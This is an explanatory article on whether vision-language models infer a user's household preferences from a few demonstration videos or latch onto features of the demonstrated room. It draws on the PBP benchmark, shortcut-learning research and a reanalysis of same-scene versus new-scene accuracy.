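# Why vision-language models may learn features of a room instead of a user's preference

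## Learning a user's preference from a few demonstrations

A household assistant, whether a physical robot or a model that steers a simulated one, receives instructions that leave many details open. In *Learning to Plan with Personalized Preferences*, Xu, Yang and colleagues (2025) give the example of a user who asks for help preparing an apple. The request doesn't specify which apple to take, whether to wash it, how to cut it or what to put it in, and people differ on these points. A preference, in this field, is a regularity in how one user wants things done that holds across rooms and objects. One example from Xu and colleagues is "fruit goes on the bed", which covers more than a single occasion when an apple was put there. *Self-Labeled Preference Transfer for Steerable Robot Manipulation* (2026) calls such choices "execution preferences" because they concern how a robot performs a task,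 not what it accomplishes.

The assistant could ask about each choice, but answering would soon take the user more effort than the apple is worth. Users could also state their preferences in advance, but Xu and colleagues argue that people keep their requests short and that many preferences are habits people find hard to put into words. The assistant can avoid both problems by learning from past behaviour. If someone has rinsed every apple for a month, it can infer without asking that they want the next one washed.

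*PARAssist* (2026) lists earlier robots that learned users' preferences from written examples, from clarifying questions, from a user's choices between pairs of driving trajectories, and from passively watching a person do their share of making a pizza. Watching a user can still leave part of a preference unclear. In an example from *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026), someone shows a robot how to carry coffee without taking much care over the mug's distance from a person, so the robot learns little about how far away to keep it and has to ask.

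Xu and colleagues built the Preference-based Planning benchmark (PBP) to measure how well models infer preferences from behaviour. It runs in OmniGibson, a simulator of household activities, and covers 50 scenes. A scene is the room or rooms where an episode takes place, including their furniture, objects, appearance and layout. The benchmark has 290 preferences. Of these, 75 concern details of a single action, such as how full to pour a cup. Another 135 are option-level preferences about where things go or how to do a subtask, such as whether to put dry food in a cabinet or on the table. The remaining 80 are sequence-level preferences about order, such as cleaning the furniture before rearranging the kitchen utensils.

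Models that worked from video often named the user's preference less accurately when the test took place in a different scene than when it used the same room and objects as the demonstrations. Xu and colleagues interpret this drop as a sign that the models tie preferences to visual features of the scene they watched, but a model can also fail in a new room for other reasons.

### What the model receives

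A demonstration is one recorded episode of the user acting, which the model receives as video or text. The "user" in PBP is a simulated robot. A program samples a preference, a scene and some objects, and a rule-based planner generates the actions. The recordings last one to five minutes and are in first person. Xu and colleagues chose this view because it has few obstructions and because head-mounted cameras could record the same view from real people. A test typically includes three demonstrations that share a preference but differ in scene or objects. Inferring the preference from so few examples is called few-shot inference.

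The larger models in PBP do this by in-context learning, which means they use examples in their input without any change to their weights. *Recursive Video In-Context Learning for Agentic Robot* (2026) traces the method from language models, where a few examples in the prompt are enough to specify a task, to models that accept images interleaved with text, and then to robots. It also cites a finding that language models rely mostly on the format of the examples and the set of possible labels, and less on which input goes with which label. A model given three examples may therefore not have learned what they were meant to teach.

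In the prompts that Xu and colleagues publish, each demonstration is labeled with its preference. The model then gets another recording and picks the matching preference from a list of all possible preferences. This is easier than describing the preference without a list, and it makes the answer simple to score.

A vision-language model (VLM) takes images or video together with text and produces text, which may be the name of a preference or a list of steps. A vision-language-action model (VLA) takes images and an instruction and produces robot movements. *Vision-Language-Action Models* (Kadam and Parsa, 2026) explains that developers make a VLA by fine-tuning a pretrained VLM to output actions, and that the term arrived with a model called RT-2. PBP mostly concerns VLMs. Its models write steps using 17 basic actions, including "pick", "place", "wash" and "cut", and scripts handle the movements.

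VLAs play a smaller part for a practical reason. Kadam and Parsa report that most VLAs take in only the current camera images, the instruction and the state of the robot's own body, so they cannot also take in three recordings of what the user did last week. Longer histories take a lot of computation to process, and policies trained on them can learn to rely on cues that do not cause the correct action. Xu and colleagues suspect a similar problem in VLMs.

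### One episode, as video and as text

Symbolic input is a text record of objects and actions that replaces the video. Xu and colleagues print such logs for three demonstrations of "put fruit on the bed". The table compares the first log with what a camera on the robot would capture. The visual details are invented because the log contains none.

| Part of the episode | What the camera records | Text log |
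|---|---|---|
| Fetching the orange | The view swings past a sunlit window and a bookshelf and closes in on an orange on a wooden counter. A gripper comes up from below and takes it. | move to orange, pick up orange |
| Putting it down | A white hallway slides by. A bed with a striped cover fills the picture, and the gripper opens. | move to bed with orange, place orange on bed |
| The apple | The same hallway and bookshelf, now from the other side. The apple stands half behind a vase. The striped cover appears again. | the same four entries, with "apple" for "orange" |
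| Fetching the DVD | The view tilts down to a grey couch, where a flat case reflects the lamp. | move to dvd, pick up dvd |
| Putting it down | A table comes into view, with a plant and two cups on it. The case ends up next to the cups. | move to table with dvd, place dvd on table |

The log omits the viewpoint, meaning the camera's height and angle and how the picture shifts as the robot turns. It also omits the lighting, the colour and texture of the walls, floor and bedspread, the objects nobody touches (the vase, the plant, the cups), and the route through the hallway. None of this is part of the preference, but all of it can stay the same between episodes in the same room. The log also omits much more than it records. At PBP's standard setting of 8 frames per second and 512 by 512 pixels, one minute of video has 480 frames and about 126 million pixels, while the log of this episode has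 twelve short entries.

But the log also identifies the round object as an orange and the furniture as a bed, and it marks where one action ends and the next begins. The simulator provides these facts, whereas a model that works from video has to recover them through grounding, which means deciding from an image which symbols are true, for example whether the apple is on the table. Replacing video with text therefore removes the need for recognition as well as the irrelevant detail.

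Outside the household setting, *Demo-ICL* (Dong, Tian and colleagues, 2026) asked models for the next step in an instructional YouTube video after giving them either written instructions or a demonstration video. Every model tested both with and without written instructions did better with them. Demonstration videos helped most of those models only slightly and made a few worse. This comparison has a similar complication, because the written instructions came from the same video the models were asked about, while the demonstration video was a different recording of a similar task. Some of the advantage of text must come from that closer match.

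### From the recording to the next action

Suppose a user always washes fruit before cutting it. To act on this in another kitchen, a model has to get through four steps.

1. **Perceive the actions.** The model has to establish what the user did. It fails here if the user rinses an apple and the model registers only that the apple moved from the counter to the sink. Good reasoning afterwards will not bring the washing back.
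2. **Infer the regularity.** The model has to find what the episodes have in common. It may register every rinse and still conclude that this user washes whatever lies beside the sink, because in the recordings the fruit always lay there. It has then learned a real regularity, but one that belongs to the kitchen and not to the user.
3. **Apply it in the new scene.** The model has to recognise the things that the preference is about. It may hold the right rule and not see that the quince on the shelf is a fruit.
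4. **Plan.** The model has to put the steps in a workable order. It may know the rule, recognise the quince, and write "cut" before "wash".

Only the second failure is the one that Xu and colleagues suspect. All four can end in the same unwashed slice of fruit.

Xu and colleagues write the task as two functions, which group these steps into pairs:

$$\mathbf{p} = f(\mathbf{O};\theta_f), \qquad \mathcal{L} = \sum_i \ell\big(g(s_i,\mathbf{p};\theta_g),\,a_i\big)$$

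**O** stands for the demonstrations and **p** for the preference, which can be a text label or a hidden representation inside the model. The function *f* covers perceiving and inferring. The function *g*, which covers applying and planning, takes the current state *s* and the preference and returns the next action. The loss adds up the penalties ℓ for actions that differ from *a*, the actions the user's preference calls for, and θ denotes the parameters of each function. When a model names the preference in words, researchers can score *f* by itself, but they cannot tell from a wrong name whether the model misperceived the actions or inferred the wrong regularity from them.

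*V-ICAL Bench* (Fan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to measuring how often current models fail at each step, though it tests them on video games, mazes and control problems, not in homes. The models saw demonstration videos and then had to act. An automated auditor, which agreed with human labels on 95 per cent of decisions, traced each poor result to the earliest stage that went wrong. For Gemini-3.6-Flash, that stage was learning the rules and strategies from the video in only 2.7 per cent of cases, reading the current state in 24.1 per cent and planning in 40.9 per cent. For Seed-2.1-Pro, the best performer, the figures were 10.8, 27.6 and 21.5 per cent.

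Inference looks like the easy part on these numbers, but we can't assume the same for PBP, because Fan and colleagues captioned every demonstration frame with the name of the action that had just produced it. The captions left the model with much less to perceive than the PBP videos would, since those come without the action sequence. The auditor also judged from visible behaviour, which is indirect evidence about what a model has inferred.

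Dong and colleagues offer a rough way to separate errors in perception from errors in transferring a preference between videos. A model they had trained answered 30.4 per cent of questions correctly when given a separate demonstration video, and 38.6 per cent when the demonstration was the same video that the question was about. Transferring from one recording to another therefore causes some of the errors. But 38.6 per cent is still low for a model that has been shown the answer, so perception must also account for a good part of them. The mix of errors also depends on the task. *ERA* (2025) found mostly reasoning and planning errors when agents planned at a high level, and more perception and reasoning errors when they controlled a robot arm directly.

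Physical execution is also difficult, and PBP leaves it to scripts. It is far from solved even when the goals are fixed in advance and no preference has to be inferred. *One Policy for 100 Household Tasks* (Larchenko, Zarin and colleagues, 2026) describes an entry to a competition of this kind, held in the same simulator. The entry used a VLA and, for some tasks, an agent running on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, and it achieved full success 27.3 per cent of the time.

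The "fruit on the bed" case shows how hard it is to work backwards from an answer to the step that failed. In the second demonstration a banana and an orange go on the bed and a club sandwich on the countertop. In the third a strawberry goes on the bed, a pen on the table and a textbook on the bookshelf. The test scene contains a grape, a pencil and a banana. Xu and colleagues print the answers of four models of the 2024 generation:

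- LLaVA-Next, an open VLM working from video, went to the bed "with grape" without having picked the grape up. It then picked up the pencil and the banana and put nothing down.
- GPT-4V, OpenAI's VLM, also working from video, placed the grape on the bed and stopped.
- Llama3, a language model working from the text logs, placed all three objects on the bed, pencil included.
- GPT-4, also working from text, placed the grape and the banana on the bed and left the pencil alone.

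LLaVA-Next's plan is broken whatever the model inferred. GPT-4V may have understood the preference and cut its plan short, or it may have copied a pattern from the videos without any notion of fruit. Llama3 received no video, so it cannot have misperceived one. Its printed answer is consistent with inferring that things in general go on the bed, or with inferring the right rule and misapplying it to the pencil. The case also does not show how an unfamiliar room affects any of these models, because the test takes place in Beechwood, the scene of the first demonstration.

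## Why a few demonstrations may not separate a preference from a feature of the room

Suppose three recordings of a user all come from one flat. Each time, fruit lies on the same wooden counter, the bed stands at the far left of the robot's view, and the robot carries the fruit to the bed. Both "fruit goes on the bed" and "things from this counter go to the far left of the view" fit all three recordings. The counter and the left side of the view are scene-specific cues, meaning features of the demonstrated scene that go along with the user's choice there but not elsewhere. Seeing the robot move a DVD from the couch to the table does not help us choose between these rules, because the DVD is not a fruit and did not come from the counter. Xu, Yang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Inferring the Unspoken*, a revised version of their PBP paper, that even one demonstration may show several regularities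 at once.

### What each recording adds

Bayes' theorem gives the amount by which each recording should shift a learner's belief. Let *R* be the rule about fruit and beds, *C* the cue about the counter and the left side, and *d*₁ to *d*ₙ the recordings. Writing the theorem once for *R* and once for *C*, and dividing, gives

$$\frac{P(R\mid d_1,\dots,d_n)}{P(C\mid d_1,\dots,d_n)}=\frac{P(R)}{P(C)}\times\prod_{i=1}^{n}\frac{P(d_i\mid R)}{P(d_i\mid C)}$$

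The left side is the posterior odds, or how much more probable the rule is than the cue after the learner has seen the recordings. The first factor on the right is the prior odds, the same ratio before the learner saw them. Each remaining factor is a likelihood ratio: the probability of what the user did if the rule is right, divided by its probability if the cue is right. Multiplying these factors assumes that the recordings are independent once we fix which explanation is true.

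In the flat, the user's preference and the feature of the room predict the same act. If users occasionally slip, both might predict it with probability 0.95, so the likelihood ratio is 0.95 / 0.95 = 1. Each demonstration then multiplies the odds between the two explanations by 1, so repeating it in the flat doesn't help tell them apart.

Suppose the rule has a prior probability of 0.20, or odds of 1 to 4. In a new room the bed may be anywhere, so the cue leads to it only by chance, say with probability 0.25. The rule predicts the bed with probability 0.95, so a recording from such a room multiplies the rule's odds by 0.95 / 0.25 = 3.8.

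| Recordings | Likelihood ratios | Odds of rule to cue | Probability of the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three in one flat | 1 × 1 × 1 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| Three hundred in one flat | 1 each | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| Two in the flat, one in a new room | 1 × 1 × 3.8 | 0.95 | 0.49 |
| One in the flat, two in new rooms | 1 × 3.8 × 3.8 | 3.61 | 0.78 |
| One in the flat, two in new rooms where the bed is usually at the far left too | 1 × 1.19 × 1.19 | 0.35 | 0.26 |

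In the last row, the cue predicts the act with probability 0.80, so the new rooms hardly separate the two explanations and the learner gains little from them. Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025) report a similar problem in robot training in *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*. They raised the number of camera viewpoints in their data from two to ten but gave each task its own viewpoint, so the added variety only created more cues. MiniVLA, a small vision-language-action model, then never succeeded when they paired tasks and viewpoints in new ways.

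We can use the same numbers to predict how the learner will do on a test. Suppose it acts on each explanation in proportion to that explanation's probability. After three recordings in the flat, it will be right 95 per cent of the time in the flat, because both explanations work there. In new rooms it will be right 0.20 × 0.95 + 0.80 × 0.25 = 39 per cent of the time. If two of the three recordings come from new rooms instead, accuracy in new rooms rises to about 80 per cent but accuracy in the flat stays at 95 per cent, so a test in the flat would not show the difference.

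In-context learning only approximates this idealised learner. In *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021) proposed that a language model infers a hidden concept shared by the examples in its prompt. But in their experiments the order of the examples affected the result, whereas order cannot change a product of probabilities, and the model sometimes did worse with examples than with none.

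Coin flips allow a closer check because we can calculate what an ideal learner would conclude. In *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025) found that every language model they tested initially overestimated the chance of heads. As flips accumulated in the prompt, the models' estimates changed roughly as Bayes' theorem requires, and most of the remaining error came from that initial overestimate. The models also gave less weight to older flips. If VLMs treat recordings the same way, a recording from a new room would count for more at the end of the prompt than at the beginning.

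Better models would not remove the ambiguity. *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference* (2025) splits the error of in-context learning into two parts: the gap between the model and an ideal learner, and the uncertainty that even the ideal learner would have. That uncertainty shrinks as the prompt gets longer, but only if the added examples help separate the preference from a feature of the room, and a fourth recording from the same flat does not.

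### Why the cue may start ahead

The prior odds of 1 to 4 are made up for the example, but there are reasons to expect a neural network to learn features of the room rather than the user's preference. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) collects many cases in which networks learned something easier than their makers intended. It defines a shortcut as a decision rule that works on data like the training data but fails when conditions change. For example, a network that has learned to look for grass may classify cows well until one appears on a beach.

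The simplest example from Geirhos and colleagues resembles the case of the fruit and the bed. A network learns to tell stars from moons in pictures where stars always appear at the top right or bottom left and moons at the top left or bottom right. It can solve the task by shape, by location, or by counting white pixels, since the moons are smaller. People go by shape, but a standard fully connected network went by location, and its accuracy dropped to chance when the shapes moved. Geirhos and colleagues add that a convolutional network, which applies the same filters all over the image, could not have taken this shortcut. Both networks have the same data, so the difference must come from their design, which helps to set the prior odds in the formula.

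In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) studied how a network's reliance on a feature depends on the feature's predictivity (how reliably it indicates the right answer) and its availability (how easily the network can extract it from the input). In one experiment they drew a circle and a square whose colours both indicated the answer, and varied their sizes. ResNet-18, an image network, relied more on the larger shape when both were equally reliable, and when the size difference was large enough, it did so even when the larger shape was less reliable. In related experiments, linear models showed little of this bias, one hidden layer was enough to produce it, and more layers made it stronger.

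Walls, floors and furniture fill most of a household video, while an apple takes up a small patch and rinsing it lasts a few seconds. The ResNet-18 evidence suggests that a model will favour features of the room. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) proves a similar result for one simple case, in which a two-layer network has to learn a rule that depends on a combination of two inputs while a simpler feature correlates with the answer. When that correlation is as strong as possible, the network always learns the simpler feature instead of the rule. The correlation in a single flat is just as strong, but training a two-layer network is very different from prompting a VLM.

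Robots that learn by imitation face a further problem because their own actions change what they see. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) describes a network that learns to drive from recordings of a human driver. If the picture includes the dashboard, the network learns to brake when the brake light is on. Braking turns the light on, but in the recordings the two always go together. With the dashboard covered, the same network learns to brake for pedestrians. Mistaking the light for a reason to brake is an example of causal confusion, and the telltale sign is that the network behaves worse when given more information.

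Testing a model on recordings similar to its training data does not reveal whether it has learned the wrong feature. De Haan and colleagues cite a driving experiment in which networks that also received the car's past positions predicted unseen human driving better than networks without them. When driving in a simulator, however, the networks with past positions covered about half the distance of the others and had nearly twice as many collisions. Researchers have not found a general fix. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) lists recent cases, including robots misled by irrelevant objects in the demonstrations, and notes that each fix so far has worked for only one case or has required an expert to keep answering questions during training.

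The shortcut can also be a goal. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent on CoinRun, a video game that rewards it for reaching a coin. During training the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When they put it elsewhere, the agent still jumped over obstacles and dodged enemies skilfully, but it usually ignored the coin and ran to the end, because it had learned to reach a place instead of an object. Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation and distinguish it from a failure of capability, where the agent gets stuck or dies. A household robot that finds its way around an unfamiliar flat well but then leaves the apple on the far left would make the same kind of mistake.

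An ideal learner would drop a rule that had always held at the first clear exception, but the number of exceptions needed to correct such an agent varies by task. In CoinRun, placing the coin at random in 2 per cent of the training levels helped greatly, and in a replication, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that scattering the coins over the last fifth of the level was enough. Langosco and colleagues also trained an agent to find cheese in the upper right corner of a maze, and it kept heading for the corner until the cheese had been spread over quite a large area.

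### Cues in the weights and cues in the prompt

All of these networks learned their shortcuts in training, from thousands of examples that changed their weights. The larger models in PBP also learn from the demonstrations in the prompt, so they can pick up a cue from either source. What a user could do about the cue depends on which source it came from.

Xing and colleagues fine-tuned π0, a VLA already trained on large robot datasets, on recordings of one task from one camera position and another task from a different position. When they gave a real robot the instruction for one task from the other task's camera position, it tended to do the task associated with that position. Fine-tuning had stored this association in the model's weights, so the association persists from one user to the next until someone retrains the model.

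A cue that a model takes from its prompt lasts only as long as the demonstrations that suggested it. Researchers can therefore check whether mistakes come from the prompt or the weights by keeping the test the same and replacing the demonstrations with others that show the same preference in a different flat. If the model's mistakes change with the flat, it took the cue from the prompt. If the mistakes stay the same, they come from the weights or from trouble with the test scene itself.

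The weights still influence what a model learns from its prompt, because training shapes the prior odds. Si, Friedman and colleagues (2023) measured this in two versions of GPT-3 in *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations*. Their prompts labeled positive film reviews 1 and negative restaurant reviews 0, so the label could stand for sentiment or topic. They then tested the models on reviews where the two rules gave different labels, such as positive restaurant reviews. Both versions showed a clear bias toward sentiment. On tasks with pairs of sentences, the original version tended to use superficial features such as shared words, while the version trained to follow instructions used meaning.

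The prior odds therefore do not always favour the shallow feature, at least in text, and training can reverse them. But GPT-3's starting preference was also hard to shift. When Si and colleagues wanted the instruction-trained version to use the less natural feature, it did so in 30.5 per cent of cases with ambiguous examples, and in only about 52 per cent when they included examples that settled which feature was intended. The coin-flip experiments suggest that models update well from poor starting points, but these results suggest that updating can also fail when the starting preference is strong.

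For household preferences, a model's strongest expectation may be about where things usually go, rather than about the user's rule or the room. It has read and seen plenty about where people keep fruit, for example. Xu and colleagues tested how well models could identify preferences from such common sense by withholding the demonstrations. Working from text, GPT-5.5 still named 82 per cent of option-level preferences, but only 19 per cent of sequence-level ones. Gemini-3.1-Pro, working from video, named 32 and 14 per cent. So for many preferences about where things go, a model that receives text already strongly favours the right rule before it sees a demonstration. Common sense helps much less with preferences about order, so the model has to rely more on the demonstrations and a misleading cue can more easily affect what it learns.

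Large current VLMs can override an expectation from training when demonstrations contradict it. In *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) showed models edited pictures, such as a peacock with three legs, and asked how many legs were visible. Models often answered "2". After sixteen demonstrations, which mixed ordinary and edited pictures where possible, the largest Qwen3-VL model gained 27.2 percentage points on edited pictures across five such tasks, but only 2.9 on ordinary ones. If the demonstrations had only taught it the answer format, the two gains should have been similar. The two smallest models in this comparison gained less, and their gains were less concentrated on edited pictures.

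Edited pictures were essential because, as Wang and colleagues point out, a model can answer correctly about an ordinary peacock either by counting its legs or by remembering that birds have two, and the answer doesn't show which it did. Three recordings in one flat have the same problem, since a model can fit all three by learning either the user's preference or a feature of the room.

Other work on multimodal in-context learning gives reasons why a model might do poorly in a new room even if it hasn't learned features of the old one. In *Mimicking or Reasoning*, Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) gave VLMs examples from one dataset and questions from another. Extra examples had reliably helped one older model when the examples and questions came from the same dataset, but now they helped little or even did harm. This resembles a drop in performance between rooms, but Huang and colleagues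 traced part of it to answer format, because a model would give a correct answer in two words when the scoring required one. They also found models copying answers from the examples.

dos Santos, Colombini and Avila (2025), in *What do vision-language models see in the context?*, tested seven VLMs on image captioning and found that they attended mostly to the text in the examples and made little use of the pictures. A model like that could hardly learn a cue from the demonstrated room, because it would barely have looked at the room. Wang and Li (2026), in *Why Multimodal In-Context Learning Lags Behind?*, gave models the same tasks in text and in images. The models did about equally well without examples, but with a few examples those working from images fell well behind. Wang and Li separate working out what the examples teach from transferring it to the new question, and they found that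 models often fail at the transfer. That would be a failure to apply the right regularity, and a stranger's kitchen could easily make it worse.

None of these experiments tested whether a VLM learns a user's preference or a feature of the user's room. Their results make it plausible that a VLM would learn such a feature from three videos, but also make several other explanations plausible.

### Conflict tests

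In a conflict test, the preference and the scene-specific cue predict different choices, so the model's choice shows which one it learned. For the user with the fruit, the test could use a new room with an apple on a similar wooden counter, a desk at the far left and the bed on the right. A model that learned the preference would put the apple on the bed, while one that learned the cue would put it on the desk. Researchers have given such tests to both infants and machines.

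The reviews in the experiment by Si and colleagues had only two possible labels, so every answer that went against one feature counted for the other. A room offers more choices, so a household test needs to count choices that fit the rule, choices that fit the cue, and choices that fit neither. It also needs a baseline for chance. Langosco and colleagues worked out how often an agent that could not see the coin would run into it by accident. The equivalent here is how often a model puts an apple on the bed without seeing any demonstrations.

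A conflict test separates only the explanations that its designers thought to separate. The CoinRun agent might have learned to move right or to move towards the tall wall at the end of the level, and Langosco and colleagues needed further experiments to show that moving right was the better description. If the desk in the new room stands beside a window, as the bed did in the old flat, an apple on the desk could mean "far left" or "by the window". An apple on the bed is also ambiguous if the bed has the same striped cover as before.

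A fall in accuracy is weaker evidence because it does not show where the model put the objects it misplaced. Two models could both get 95 per cent right in the old flat and 39 per cent in new rooms, but for different reasons. One might put nearly all of its misplaced apples on whatever stands at the far left. The other might scatter them over desks, shelves and chairs because it has trouble recognising fruit and beds in unfamiliar surroundings. The first has learned a feature of the room, while the second may well have learned the user's preference.

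A robot's success rate can also stay flat while its reliance on a shortcut weakens. Xing and colleagues measured how often their robots succeeded and, separately, how often they did the wrong task suggested by the viewpoint. As the training data became more varied, the robots first stopped following the viewpoint and only later began to complete the right task. In between, their success rate was still zero.

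The formula for the posterior odds also applies to researchers' conclusions. Suppose one hypothesis is that a model learned features of the room, and the other is that it perceives less well in new rooms. If a fall in accuracy is about equally likely under both, the likelihood ratio is close to 1, and seeing the fall should barely change anyone's mind about which is true. PBP's new-scene condition changes the room without arranging for a particular cue to lead to a particular wrong answer, so researchers have to use the size and pattern of the drop to tell the two hypotheses apart.

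## Comparing the same room with a new room

Xu and colleagues ran PBP in two conditions to test whether a preference inferred in one room carries over to another. In the same-scene condition, the demonstrations and the test share a room and its objects, while in the new-scene condition they share only the preference. They published the current results at EMNLP 2026, a conference on language processing. The 2025 version of the paper reports the same comparison for older models.

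### The test and the models

PBP has 5,000 test groups that use more than 3,000 object models. Each group pairs three demonstrations with a query, which consists of a scene and an instruction that does not specify the preference. The main experiments cover only option-level and sequence-level preferences, because Xu and colleagues wanted cases that a model cannot solve by imitating the demonstrations.

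The model picks its answer from a list of preferences. A random guess among the 80 sequence-level preferences would be right 1.25 per cent of the time, and less often if the list held all 290. Unlike in the prompt described earlier, the demonstrations in the prompt used for the main 2026 results are unlabelled, so the model also has to work out which of the user's habits matters for the instruction.

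The test's list contains only preferences, so a model that had learned "things from this counter go to the far left" could not give that answer. It would have to choose a preference instead, and its wrong choice would get the same score as one made by a model that had misread the video.

Three of the models in the scene comparison take video as input. LLaVA-NeXT, an open model with 7 billion parameters, receives 32 frames per recording. EILEV is a smaller model designed to learn from examples of first-person video. Gemini-3.1-Pro, from Google, receives one frame per second. The other two models, DeepSeek-v4-pro and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, receive the simulator's record of the scene and actions as text.

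GPT-5.5 also accepts video, but Xu and colleagues gave it only text, so every comparison between video and text in this experiment also compares different models. One result suggests that the input affects overall accuracy more than the strength of the model does. Llama3-8B, a small model from 2024, named 70 per cent of preferences correctly from text, while Gemini-3.1-Pro named 58 per cent from video. But Llama3-8B was not part of the scene comparison, so this result doesn't show whether models given video or text lose more accuracy when the room changes.

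In the "put fruit on the bed" case, the demonstrations take place in three different scenes. A same-scene version would set all the demonstrations and the test in one scene, such as Beechwood, with the same orange, apple and DVD each time.

The 2026 version reprints the case with the same plan but with GPT-4.1 in place of GPT-4. Even this plan, the best one, doesn't move the pencil. Xu and colleagues add that the pencil should ideally have gone on the table, like the pen in the third demonstration.

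The paper attributes the incomplete plans of the two video models, LLaVA-Next and GPT-4V, to copying patterns of action, such as "move to" and "pick up", from the recordings. This fault differs from learning features of a room, because a model that copies the actions in a demonstration without learning the preference behind them would also do badly in the room where it watched the user. This example also requires the model to produce a plan, whereas the scene comparison scores only whether the model names the right preference.

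### What happened when the room changed

The table gives the percentage of preferences that each model named correctly with no demonstrations, in the same scene and in a new scene. The last two rows come from the 2025 version.

| Model | Input | Option: none | Option: same | Option: new | Sequence: none | Sequence: same | Sequence: new |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-NeXT | video | 15.47 | 33.25 | 36.87 | 8.13 | 33.12 | 24.85 |
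| EILEV | video | 4.77 | 46.93 | 38.33 | 0.00 | 37.53 | 32.69 |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | video | 31.92 | 65.89 | 63.28 | 14.28 | 68.21 | 52.10 |
| DeepSeek-v4-pro | text | 83.55 | 95.18 | 91.28 | 18.58 | 86.42 | 76.48 |
| GPT-5.5 | text | 82.01 | 95.01 | 92.48 | 18.71 | 86.90 | 78.01 |
| GPT-4V (2025) | video | 29.42 | 53.24 | 48.48 | 0.00 | 39.42 | 37.50 |
| GPT-4 (2025) | text | 73.87 | 86.32 | 86.27 | 9.42 | 70.27 | 68.42 |

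Xu and colleagues give the most weight to the sequence level because a single frame cannot show the order in which a user does things. At that level, Gemini-3.1-Pro lost 16.1 percentage points in the new scene, compared with 9.9 for DeepSeek-v4-pro and 8.9 for GPT-5.5. They see this as support for their view that video models partly learn the scene, and argue that a preference expressed in words does not depend on pixels.

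Gemini's result fits this reading, but the results of the other two video models fit it less well. LLaVA-NeXT lost 8.3 points at the sequence level and EILEV lost 4.8, both less than either text model. Xu and colleagues nevertheless cite EILEV as an example of video models losing more, and describe the text models as losing little.

At the option level, Gemini lost 2.6 points, GPT-5.5 lost 2.5, DeepSeek lost 3.9 and EILEV lost 8.6, while LLaVA-NeXT gained 3.6. Xu and colleagues treat LLaVA-NeXT's two option-level scores as nearly indistinguishable because the model is right only about a third of the time. That is reasonable, and the same caution should apply to its drop at the sequence level, where its scores are even lower.

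They also write that option-level accuracy was more stable than sequence-level accuracy for every model, but EILEV lost more at the option level. They suggest that common sense about where things go made up for some of the loss. This explanation fits the text models, whose option-level accuracy was already high without demonstrations. It fits Gemini less well, because about half of its accuracy in new scenes came from the demonstrations rather than common sense.

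In the 2025 version, the contrast between video and text appeared at the option level, where GPT-4V lost 4.8 points and GPT-4 lost 0.05. At the sequence level, each lost about 1.9 points. In the 2026 version, Gemini and GPT-5.5 show a clear contrast at the sequence level and almost none at the option level. A tendency to learn features of the room might well affect one kind of preference more than the other, but it doesn't obviously explain why the affected kind would switch from one generation of models to the next.

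### Four ways to measure the fall

Percentage points are not the only way to compare these losses, and they can mislead when models start from very different levels. A model that falls from 90 to 80 per cent makes twice as many mistakes as before. A model that falls from 50 to 40 per cent makes only a fifth more. One common alternative is the log odds, the natural logarithm of the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong:

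$$\text{log odds}(p)=\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

Gemini's sequence-level accuracy falls from 68.21 to 52.10 per cent, which lowers its log odds by 0.68, from 0.76 to 0.08. DeepSeek's log odds fall by 0.67, from 1.85 to 1.18. The two declines are about the same on this scale, although Gemini was given videos and DeepSeek was given text.

| Model | Points lost | Share of correct answers lost | Increase in wrong answers | Fall in log odds |
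|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-NeXT (video) | 8.3 | 25% | 12% | 0.40 |
| EILEV (video) | 4.8 | 13% | 8% | 0.21 |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro (video) | 16.1 | 24% | 51% | 0.68 |
| DeepSeek-v4-pro (text) | 9.9 | 12% | 73% | 0.67 |
| GPT-5.5 (text) | 8.9 | 10% | 68% | 0.63 |

Which column we should trust depends on how a new room affects a model. If it makes the model fail on a fixed share of the inferences it would otherwise get right, the share of correct answers lost is the natural measure, and Xu and colleagues' conclusion holds up, though EILEV is barely worse than DeepSeek. If a new room instead makes every question harder by a similar amount, the log odds are more suitable, and no gap remains between Gemini and the text models. We can't tell from the averages which assumption is closer to the truth.

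At the option level, Gemini even had the smallest fall in log odds, at 0.11, compared with 0.44 for GPT-5.5 and 0.63 for DeepSeek. DeepSeek's option-level error rate rose from 4.8 to 8.7 per cent, which is a small change in points but about 80 per cent more mistakes.

We can also compare the share of the demonstrations' benefit that each model loses in a new room. To calculate it, we subtract the model's accuracy without demonstrations from both scores, assuming that this baseline would be about the same in either condition. At the sequence level, Gemini loses 30 per cent of the benefit, compared with 13 per cent for GPT-5.5 and 15 per cent for DeepSeek, as the scene-learning hypothesis predicts. At the option level, Gemini instead loses the least, at 8 per cent, compared with 19 per cent for GPT-5.5 and 34 per cent for DeepSeek. The text models gained only 12 or 13 points from the demonstrations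 at this level, so a drop of a few points is a large share of their benefit.

Gemini's fall at the sequence level is substantial on every scale, which matters to anyone who wants to use the model in a home. The evidence that video models as a group lose more than text models is much weaker, because it depends on the level and the measure.

### The demonstrations change too

The two conditions differ in more than whether the model knows the test room. In the same-scene condition, all the demonstrations come from one room. In the new-scene condition, they differ from the test and also from one another. A full experiment would vary these two things separately:

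| | Test in a demonstrated room | Test in a new room |
|---|---|---|
| **All demonstrations in one room** | PBP's same-scene condition | not in the comparison |
| **Demonstrations in several rooms** | not in the comparison | PBP's new-scene condition |

The top right cell matters most for a household assistant. It covers an assistant that has watched its user in one kitchen and then has to help in a rented holiday flat. A scene-specific cue should also do the most harm here, because nothing in the demonstrations contradicts the cue, but it no longer holds in the test.

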